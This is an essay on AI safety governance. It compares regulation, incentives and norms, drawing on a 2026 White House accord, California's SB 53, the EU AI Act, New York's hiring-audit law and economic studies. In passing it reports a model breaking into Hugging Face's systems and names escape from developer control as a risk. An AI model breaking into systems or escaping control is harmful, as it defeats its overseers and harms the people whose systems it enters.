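# Institutional incentives and safety norms as conditions for safe AI

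## Regulation, incentives and norms, and the claim that safe AI needs all three

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Public debate about it tends to focus on what the law should require of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) and how to punish those that fall short. Many people who work on AI safety doubt that law alone is enough. They think safety also depends on what companies, funders, markets and governments reward, and on whether researchers and officials come to see caution as the proper way to act.

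Others argue that safety depends mostly on binding rules with penalties, because pledges and professional attitudes weaken as soon as they conflict with financial or competitive interests. Part of the disagreement is verbal, since people use "regulation", "incentive" and "norm" loosely and sometimes interchangeably.

### One rule in four forms

Regulation here means binding legal rules on AI that a public authority can enforce with penalties. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or state that no court or regulator can enforce as such. An institutional incentive is a benefit or disadvantage that an organisation, market, funder or state attaches to a choice, such as pay, funding, liability or market position. A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of person or state, and breaking it brings disapproval.

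If a law requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, a regulator can fine a developer that skips the test or block the release, whatever the industry thinks of the test. Legislators must first define which models the law covers and what counts as a test, and the regulator needs a way to find out what testing was done.

Now suppose that no such law exists, but a public research agency pays for computing time only if the developer tests first. A developer that dislikes testing can turn the money down and skip the tests without breaking the law. The condition's influence depends on how much the developer needs the money, so a company with other backers can ignore it.

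The same rule can also be a professional expectation. Engineers may come to believe that competent engineers don't release systems without testing them. Nobody pays a fine for breaking the rule, but colleagues object, a senior researcher refuses to sign off, and good candidates take jobs elsewhere. This pressure can affect details that an outside inspector would miss, such as how hard the testers tried, but it lasts only as long as colleagues care about the rule.

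The United States has mostly relied on voluntary commitments rather than binding regulation. In July 2023, seven leading companies promised the White House that they would put their systems through internal and external security testing before release, as the think tank Center for a New American Security described at the time (CNAS, 2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the promises to hold until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

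Three years later the federal government was still using voluntary measures. It finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework may guide the companies that have seen it, but outsiders who cannot read it have no way to recognise a breach and so can hardly disapprove of one.

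Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea goes back to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could amount to regulation in most respects or only give advice, depending on whether the government backs it.

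The categories overlap at other points too. A fine enforces regulation by imposing a cost, and liability is created by law but works as an incentive. Still, regulation forbids or requires a choice, whereas an incentive leaves the choice open and makes it more or less attractive.

### What makes a standard a norm

Political scientists who study how states change their behaviour have settled on defining a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*). A norm applies to someone as a doctor, as an engineer or as the government of a nuclear power, and it differs from other rules because it carries a sense that an actor with that identity ought to comply.

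Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for indirect evidence. People respond to violations with disapproval or stigma, and to compliance with praise or, when they take the norm for granted, no reaction at all. People who break a norm also tend to explain themselves. When the United States kept land mines in Korea, its officials gave reasons for doing so. Finnemore and Sikkink read those reasons as evidence that a norm against mines was emerging, because without one the officials would have had nothing to justify. They deliberately separate the existence of a norm from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so a norm can exist, in their sense, even when many actors violate it.

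AI still falls short by this measure. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, rightly focuses on disapproval when he compares AI with aviation. He says people do not tolerate crashes of commercial airliners, "but we do tolerate significant AI failures".

Finnemore and Sikkink point out that people who promote a norm never consider it bad, and that slavery rested on a widely shared belief that it was appropriate. A laboratory can likewise have a strong norm of shipping quickly. Evidence that norms shape conduct is therefore not enough to show that they make it safer.

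In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a test for social norms based on individuals' preferences and expectations. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know of it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is that they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation). The second is that they believe enough others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). The preference can lapse when either expectation fails.

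An engineer who tests every model because other engineers do, and because colleagues would think less of anyone who did not, is following a norm in Bicchieri's sense. An engineer who tests only because testing finds faults has a useful habit, and one who would keep testing even if the whole industry had stopped and nobody cared is acting on moral conviction.

Under the stricter definition, a norm can collapse without anyone's values changing, if people learn that a rival skipped the tests and got away with it. Private opinion is also a poor guide to whether a norm exists, since everyone in a company might favour caution while believing that everyone else would find it tiresome.

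Events in September 2026 show how normative and empirical expectations can diverge. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Elon Musk and others said publicly that AI development needed to slow down. Such statements can change normative expectations, because each company now knows what the others say ought to happen. They do little to change empirical expectations until somebody slows down. Huamani and Chan pointed out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that the proposals instead depended on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation.

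### Constraining developers and persuading them

Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, asks how to get AI developers to choose designs that are good for society. Baum distinguishes extrinsic measures, which are constraints or incentives that induce developers to choose such designs even if they do not want to, from intrinsic measures, which make them want to. Bans on certain designs and grants for safer ones are extrinsic. The intrinsic measures Baum lists include cultivating social norms within AI communities, using messengers whom developers respect, framing the message in more appealing ways, and stigmatizing harmful work.

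Baum complained that earlier research had concentrated on extrinsic measures, although intrinsic ones are at least as important. The stronger part of the argument is about how the two interact. People react to the extrinsic measures that apply to them, and their reaction can decide whether a measure succeeds. In Baum's example, laws that make dog owners clean up after their animals mostly work, although the authorities rarely enforce them. People resent other rules, and a few backfire. A legislator who ignores what developers think of a rule may therefore misjudge how much enforcement it will need.

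Baum recognised that there was little evidence for this in AI. Little research existed on promoting beneficial AI, so the paper draws on fields such as environmental protection. Its examples make the interaction plausible, but they do not show how large it is among people who build frontier models, or whether it persists when billions of dollars depend on a release date.

The division also doesn't fit neatly with Bicchieri's account. Baum counts norms as intrinsic because they lead developers to think they should pursue beneficial AI. On Bicchieri's account, a person may follow a norm without caring about its purpose, because they expect others to comply and to disapprove of a breach. To that person, the norm feels much like an extrinsic constraint, with colleagues in place of the regulator. It becomes fully intrinsic only when developers hold the standard as their own, and a company can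 comply outwardly long before that happens. In practice, the difference shows when colleagues stop watching, because developers who follow the norm only to avoid disapproval then have less reason to comply.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brings these distinctions together. President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term the administration has adopted for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump posted the two-page text on Truth Social.

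The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of its wording. The commitment starts from the belief that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and sets out "four layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

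The September text had no dates. Those came from a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the administration's AI task force. Reuters covered the meeting in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House statement on the meeting names SpaceX, xAI's parent, instead of xAI.

| Layer | What the companies promised in September | What they agreed in December |
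|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) in training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
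| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor, but they will only "aim" to have the board committee meet. The minimum standards are internal. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before its auditor had examined any models.

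Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. He also praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" and said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball noted that he did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that deceive consumers. A false public claim about safety might count as deception. The definition of a voluntary commitment includes the words "as such" because no authority can enforce the promise itself, though a company that lies about keeping it may still face action under other laws.

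So the Accord is a voluntary commitment, but it is less clear whether it expresses a norm or could create one. Six rivals signed it publicly, which gives each some reason to expect that the others will comply and will notice a failure. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Finnemore and Sikkink describe the kind of evidence that would help show whether a norm exists, such as whether a company that misses a date feels obliged to explain itself or is met with indifference. As of early December 2026, the dates had not yet arrived.

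### The argument in four premises

The claim that safe AI needs law, incentives and norms together can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. Safety depends on choices that law cannot fully specify or observe.
2. Where law does not reach, conduct follows incentives and norms.
3. Present incentives favour speed.
4. Governments pass and enforce safety law only when their own incentives and norms support it.

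If law leaves some choices open, and incentives and norms settle them, then AI safety depends partly on things other than law. If those incentives favour speed, someone must change them or norms must be strong enough to resist them. Governments could write more law, but whether they do also depends on incentives and norms.

The limits of law are easiest to see in small decisions. A statute can require a test, but it has trouble making the tester try in earnest, or making an engineer report an odd result late on a Friday. Trump made a similar point when he defended self-policing, telling reporters that the models were very complex and that it was hard for someone to come and get into them. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that technological advance had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House report on AI. Both had political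 reasons for saying so. A critic can reply that what inspectors see depends partly on their powers and budget, and that they can be expected to see little if the legislature provides neither.

The seemingly obvious claim that conduct follows incentives and norms where no law applies is incomplete, because some people act on conviction regardless of their incentives or what their colleagues think. Good conduct may also not be enough, since a careful developer with every reason to be safe may not know how to make a model safe. The argument is about the care developers take, which is only one of the things safety requires.

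Huamani and Chan listed domestic and global competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from the president among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. They also said Anthropic and OpenAI were heading towards stock market flotations that could break records. Duball cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had called for faster testing of models, and that staff concerns about security went unheeded months before a model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

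Huang rejected the premise at the signing, saying there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Some incentives do support his view. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI said it would hold off on a flotation in 2026 while it continued its safety work. The premise is best read as a claim about the balance of incentives, which can shift.

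The politics of the Accord fit the premise about governments fairly well. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke at the unveiling of preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump opposes federal legislation, and Congress is at an impasse, but state legislatures have continued to pass narrower laws on chatbots and automated decisions.

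The premise is informative only if it means that officials' shared sense of what a responsible government does makes a difference beyond electoral and commercial pressure. If "incentives and norms" covers everything that could influence a government, from votes and lobbying to news coverage of a disaster, the premise cannot be false.

### Insufficient law, necessary norms, sufficient norms

Participants in the debate often conflate three conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that regulation is not sufficient. A single serious harm that a good law failed to prevent would establish it, and even people who want far more law can accept it. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, dismissing self-policing and calling for legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers. These demands cover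 law and incentives but not norms.

Pascal's position shows why we cannot conclude that norms are necessary just because regulation is insufficient. Incentives might fill the gap. A court can hold a developer liable for damage after it occurs without having specified in advance how the developer should have tested. Liability may therefore work where legislators cannot write the right rule beforehand, at least for harms small enough that the company survives to pay.

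The case for norms is strongest for choices that outsiders cannot observe. A bonus, an insurance discount or a funding condition works only if someone can tell whether the developer has earned it, and a half-hearted test that looks thorough earns the same reward as a thorough one. Colleagues can often tell the two apart. Even for these choices, though, norms may not be necessary. Baum's example of dog owners suggests the more cautious claim that a supportive norm greatly reduces the enforcement a law needs and a hostile one increases it.

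The claim that norms are enough is much bolder. Trump's position comes close to it, though he keeps criminal investigators in reserve. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a milder view. He calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation and adds that it leaves other questions unanswered. Bicchieri's account gives a reason to doubt that norms are enough. If companies follow a standard on condition that others do, a developer that suspects its rivals of cutting corners has much less reason to hold back, and a norm alone offers no way to check the suspicion.

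The signatories accepted a weaker claim, in a clause of the Accord saying that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was "a start".

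## Whether law alone can make AI safe

Cars, aircraft and medicines all became much safer after governments began to regulate them, and supporters of strict AI law reasonably ask why AI should be different. Anyone who thinks safety depends on choices that law cannot fully specify or observe has to explain why binding rules seem to have worked so well in these other dangerous industries.

### What binding rules did for cars and aircraft

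American cars are a useful test because manufacturers tried to sell safety before any law required it. In 1956 Ford ran a safety campaign that offered seat belts for an extra $9, but it gained no competitive edge (Arbel, *Catalytic Regulation*, 2026). The industry concluded that safety didn't sell. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and federal standards required belts in new cars from 1968. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to below 1.5 in recent years.

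The law did not achieve this by itself. Roads and emergency medicine improved over the same decades. Belts also protect only the people who wear them, and in the early 1980s, well over a decade after the mandate, only about one American driver in seven did. From 1984 states began requiring people to wear belts, police fined drivers who didn't, and public campaigns helped make it a habit. Today about nine in ten drivers wear one. Law, penalties and habit changed together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

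Commercial aviation had even more advantages. Crashes are public, and investigators can usually find the cause. In the United States the body that investigates crashes is separate from the regulator. Since 1976 NASA has also run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes, with some protection from penalties. The system collects information that inspectors would not otherwise see, and it works only because pilots and controllers are willing to report. Pilots also risk dying in the same crash as their passengers, which gives them a reason to be careful that no developer of a language model has to the same degree.

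A safety law for AI would have fewer of these advantages. Legislators must know what to require and must get it passed. Officials must then detect breaches, punish them and keep the law up to date. The law can fail at any of these steps.

### Knowing what to require

No way of measuring whether an AI system is safe is as widely accepted as crash tests are for cars. The European Union ran into this problem with its AI Act, the broadest AI law so far. The Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties were due to start in August 2026.

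The Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were also due to apply in August 2026. They set general goals, such as accuracy and robustness, and leave the details to technical standards, but the standards bodies fell behind schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies would have struggled to comply with unfinished standards, and worries about European competitiveness also contributed to the proposal.

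New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city. They must have an independent auditor check each tool every year for bias by race and sex, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city's rules specify which figures an audit must report but, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law sets no limit on bias, so an employer whose tool strongly favours men can comply by having it audited, publishing the results and notifying candidates, although other discrimination laws still apply.

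Legislators also have to decide whom to regulate and how strictly, and a mistake in either decision can do harm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a mathematical model in which a weak rule makes a product less safe than no rule. In their model, one firm creates a general-purpose AI model and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist firm then adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes, and can make it safer.

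In the simplest version, each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Revenue equals the product's final level of safety, because customers pay more for a safer product. Suppose the two firms split this revenue evenly. With no rule, each firm adds safety until the next improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.50.

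Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist alone to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets the general developer stop investing. The specialist must then reach 0.49 by itself, and it will, because its half of the revenue (0.245) still just covers the cost (0.240). The general developer collects 0.245 and spends nothing, which is better than the 0.1875 it earned before. Without the rule, it would have earned less by not investing, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25 and left less revenue to share.

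| Minimum safety level | Safety the general developer provides | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the general developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but on the same assumptions any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers the product's safety to that minimum, so the loss can approach a quarter. The range of minimums that reduce safety widens as the general developer's share of revenue grows. In Laufer and colleagues' own version of the example, the firms bargain over the split. The general developer gets about 88 per cent of the revenue, and safety again falls to 0.49. A minimum at or above 0.50 cannot reduce safety in this way.

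The last row of the table shows why the same model also supports regulation. When the regulator binds both firms, safety doubles and both earn more. Both would want that outcome without a rule, but neither could rely on the other. Once the general developer paid for its part, the specialist would gain by adding less safety than it promised. A binding rule removes that temptation, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

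Laufer points out in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model does not measure any existing law. It also assumes that the regulator can express safety as a number and that penalties are strict enough to secure compliance, two of the most doubtful assumptions for AI. The model is useful in practice because it shows where to place a rule. The EU puts duties on both the makers of general-purpose AI models and the companies that build on them. New York put its duties on employers, although most of them lease their tools from vendors that train and maintain the AI models.

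Weak rules may still have benefits that the model leaves out. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) would prefer an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, but considers lighter rules worth examining because they may be easier to pass.

### Passing the law

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, and enacted almost 150 of them. The bills deal with subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making and rogue AI, so the number of bills is a poor guide to how well the law covers the most dangerous systems.

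Governments have often regulated dangerous products only after people died. The United States began to require evidence that new medicines were safe before sale in 1938, a year after an untested remedy killed more than 100 people. Waiting for deaths before regulating AI is worrying if the first disaster could be very large. Competition between countries also makes governments more reluctant to regulate. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a belief among policymakers since 2022 that removing safety oversight will make their countries dominant in AI and therefore secure. Abiri argues that removing it leaves every country in greater danger.

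While the federal government relied on voluntary commitments, California acted first on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

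Companies try to shape the laws that will bind them, and the public rarely sees the drafts. On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

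Under the draft, independent evaluators would check developers and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found Anthropic's version much weaker. Under it, evaluators could certify themselves without needing a licence or meeting any standards. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking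 it would harm the developer, its users and the public, but according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research.

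Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests won out over its safety concerns. The company's recent history suggests another motive as well. According to Fast Company Middle East, the US government required Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A company with that experience might want a court to check the government's power over it, even if it sincerely wanted strong safety law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reproduces a statement in which an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been promoting the same proposals to federal and state lawmakers since June.

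Whatever the motive, the provisions that critics attacked would all have benefited Anthropic, which proposed them. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Outside pressure had some effect, but only because someone leaked the text. Congress has not adopted the draft, so it is better evidence of how companies try to influence law than of how often they succeed.

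### Detecting breaches

New York's hiring law offers some of the best evidence on what happens after an AI law takes effect. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents as a job seeker might, five months after the law came into force. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent).

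These figures do not mean that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two companies could therefore use identical software, and only one might have to commission an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets the test. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the results to itself. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

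The audits that employers did publish are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group, and in American practice a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them.

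Enforcement depended on complaints, but applicants were unlikely to know they had anything to complain about. The city received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's account of the law. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the student study, concluded in its summary, *New Research*, that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the audits and notices.

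In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. When they tested the city's telephone hotline, 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

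Wright and colleagues mainly blamed the design of the law, which gave employers too much discretion and the department no power to go looking for violations. The comptroller blamed the department as well, because it had a formal workbook for checking compliance and could consult the city's technology office, but used neither when it assessed possible violations. A legislature can amend a bad definition, but it has less control over whether officials do careful work with the tools they already have.

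Hiring software is an imperfect guide to frontier AI. A frontier regulator's job would be easier in some ways, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and everyone knows who they are. Inspectors could work inside those companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at nuclear power plants. But frontier models are much harder to inspect. A bias audit mostly involves dividing one selection rate by another. An inspector of a frontier model must also judge how hard the testers tried to get dangerous help from it.

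### Punishing breaches

A penalty deters a company only if its size, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the law. New York's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though the law does not make clear whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit could help the plaintiffs. An employer with embarrassing audit results may therefore find it cheaper to ignore the law than to obey it.

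Fines are only part of a law's effect. Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. Like Baum's dog owners, they changed their behavior before they had any reason to fear a fine. This may have protected some applicants from biased software, but it may also have returned them to human recruiters whose biases nobody audits.

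California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The law's main duties fall on companies with annual revenues above $500 million, for which that is a modest sum. The EU can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine grows with the company.

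SB 53 holds developers to frameworks that they write themselves, so a loosely worded framework is harder to break or enforce. In an early dispute over the law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated it when releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had not put in place the safeguards its own framework required in such cases. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

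Fines are a limited safeguard against the worst harms, because they come after the event and cannot make up for a catastrophe. A law to prevent such harms has to let someone stop a release in advance, often on disputed evidence. That is why the standard of proof in Anthropic's draft drew so much criticism. If the government must show that a disaster is both foreseeable and imminent, it may be able to act only when little time remains.

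### Keeping the rule current

New York City took more than three years to put its hiring law into effect. A city council member sponsored the bill in early 2020, the council passed it in late 2021, and the city then delayed it twice, until July 2023. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT, giving employers access to a kind of software that hardly anyone had used when the council first debated the bill.

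Legal definitions also go out of date quickly. Some laws, such as the EU AI Act, which Laufer and colleagues cite, identify powerful models by whether the computation used to train them exceeds a threshold. Computation is easy to measure, and developers know the figure before release. But as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computation, new models below the threshold can be as dangerous as those it was meant to cover.

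Lawmakers can deal with this by letting an agency update the details. American aviation and medicines regulators issue new rules without a new statute from Congress, and the EU allows the Commission to adjust the AI Act's computation threshold. Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim finds this indefensible in a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027.

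A flexible law lets an agency tighten rules quickly, but the agency can also loosen them quickly or use them against a company the government dislikes. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic is more afraid of government action against it than of the government being unable to regulate everyone. Legislators have to choose between a rigid law that falls behind the technology and a flexible one that depends on the judgement of whoever runs the agency. Either way, safety depends partly on people whose conduct the law does not determine.

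### The case for binding rules over ethics codes

People who want stronger law can accept much of this and still think talk of norms is a distraction. Companies have signed codes of ethics for years. In 2020, Microsoft and IBM joined the Vatican in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which admirers have called the "gold standard" for AI practice. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* calls such self-regulation commendable but argues for enforceable standards that apply to everyone. Otherwise, some companies will cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to deal with the consequences.

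The White House Accord has revived the argument. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that it lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (Atlantic Council, 2026) concludes that the Accord can work, but only with binding enforcement or federal oversight. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue that many Americans distrust AI and that only swift action by Congress can restore their confidence.

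This case has force because the principles in a code are usually so broad that almost any conduct can be made to fit them, and nobody has the job of finding breaches. An enforceable law can also assure a careful company that others are bound too. In Laufer's model, this assurance is why binding both firms makes the product safer.

Supporters of law can also answer the evidence from New York by arguing that Local Law 144 failed because it was weak, which is a reason to write a better law. The city could require vendors as well as employers to commission audits, and create a public register so that a missing audit is easy to spot. It could give the department power to investigate without a complaint, and let applicants sue. The department has already agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

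That answer refutes the view that norms can replace law, but not the premise that law cannot govern some choices. Wheeler's complaint about the Accord applies in part to SB 53, a binding law that still lets developers write the frameworks they must follow. A stricter law could specify what the frameworks contain, but legislators would need to know which tests show that a model is safe, and the EU's unfinished standards suggest that this is difficult.

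Careful enforcement is also hard to legislate. New York could order its staff to use the workbook they had ignored, but someone would still have to check that they used it carefully.

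## How legal rules weaken or strengthen the motive to act safely

However well New York designs its enforcement, it will depend partly on officials wanting to do their jobs properly. Motives matter just as much inside regulated companies, since an engineer who wants a model to be safe will look for faults that no rule mentions. Incentives and norms may guide conduct where law does not reach. But a law can also change how much people care about safety, and so improve or damage conduct that no inspector sees.

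Baum argues that people's reactions can determine whether a rule works, citing dog owners who obey a rule with hardly any enforcement. Baum's opposite example is a proposed amendment to the American constitution that would ban flag burning. Some people believe the ban would lead to more flag burning, as a protest against government censorship. AI researchers who saw a safety rule as an attack on open science might defy it for similar reasons.

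Neither example is strong evidence. The flag amendment has never passed, so the backlash is only a prediction. The usual story about dog owners comes from Berkeley, California, and the economist Patricia Funk called it anecdotal (Funk, 2004, *Is there an expressive function of Law?*). Nobody had checked whether the streets were already getting cleaner before the law, or whether they also got cleaner in cities without one. Economists have better evidence from cases where they could count what people did before and after a penalty changed.

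### The day-care experiment

The best-known case is a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, described in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000). The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the child. The parents' contract specified no consequence for lateness. The researchers counted late pick-ups for four weeks in 1998. Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later the six centres dropped the fine, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

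| Period | Late pick-ups per week, average fined centre | Late pick-ups per week, average centre without a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the day-care centres that fined parents for picking up their children late, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say their data cannot rule out either.

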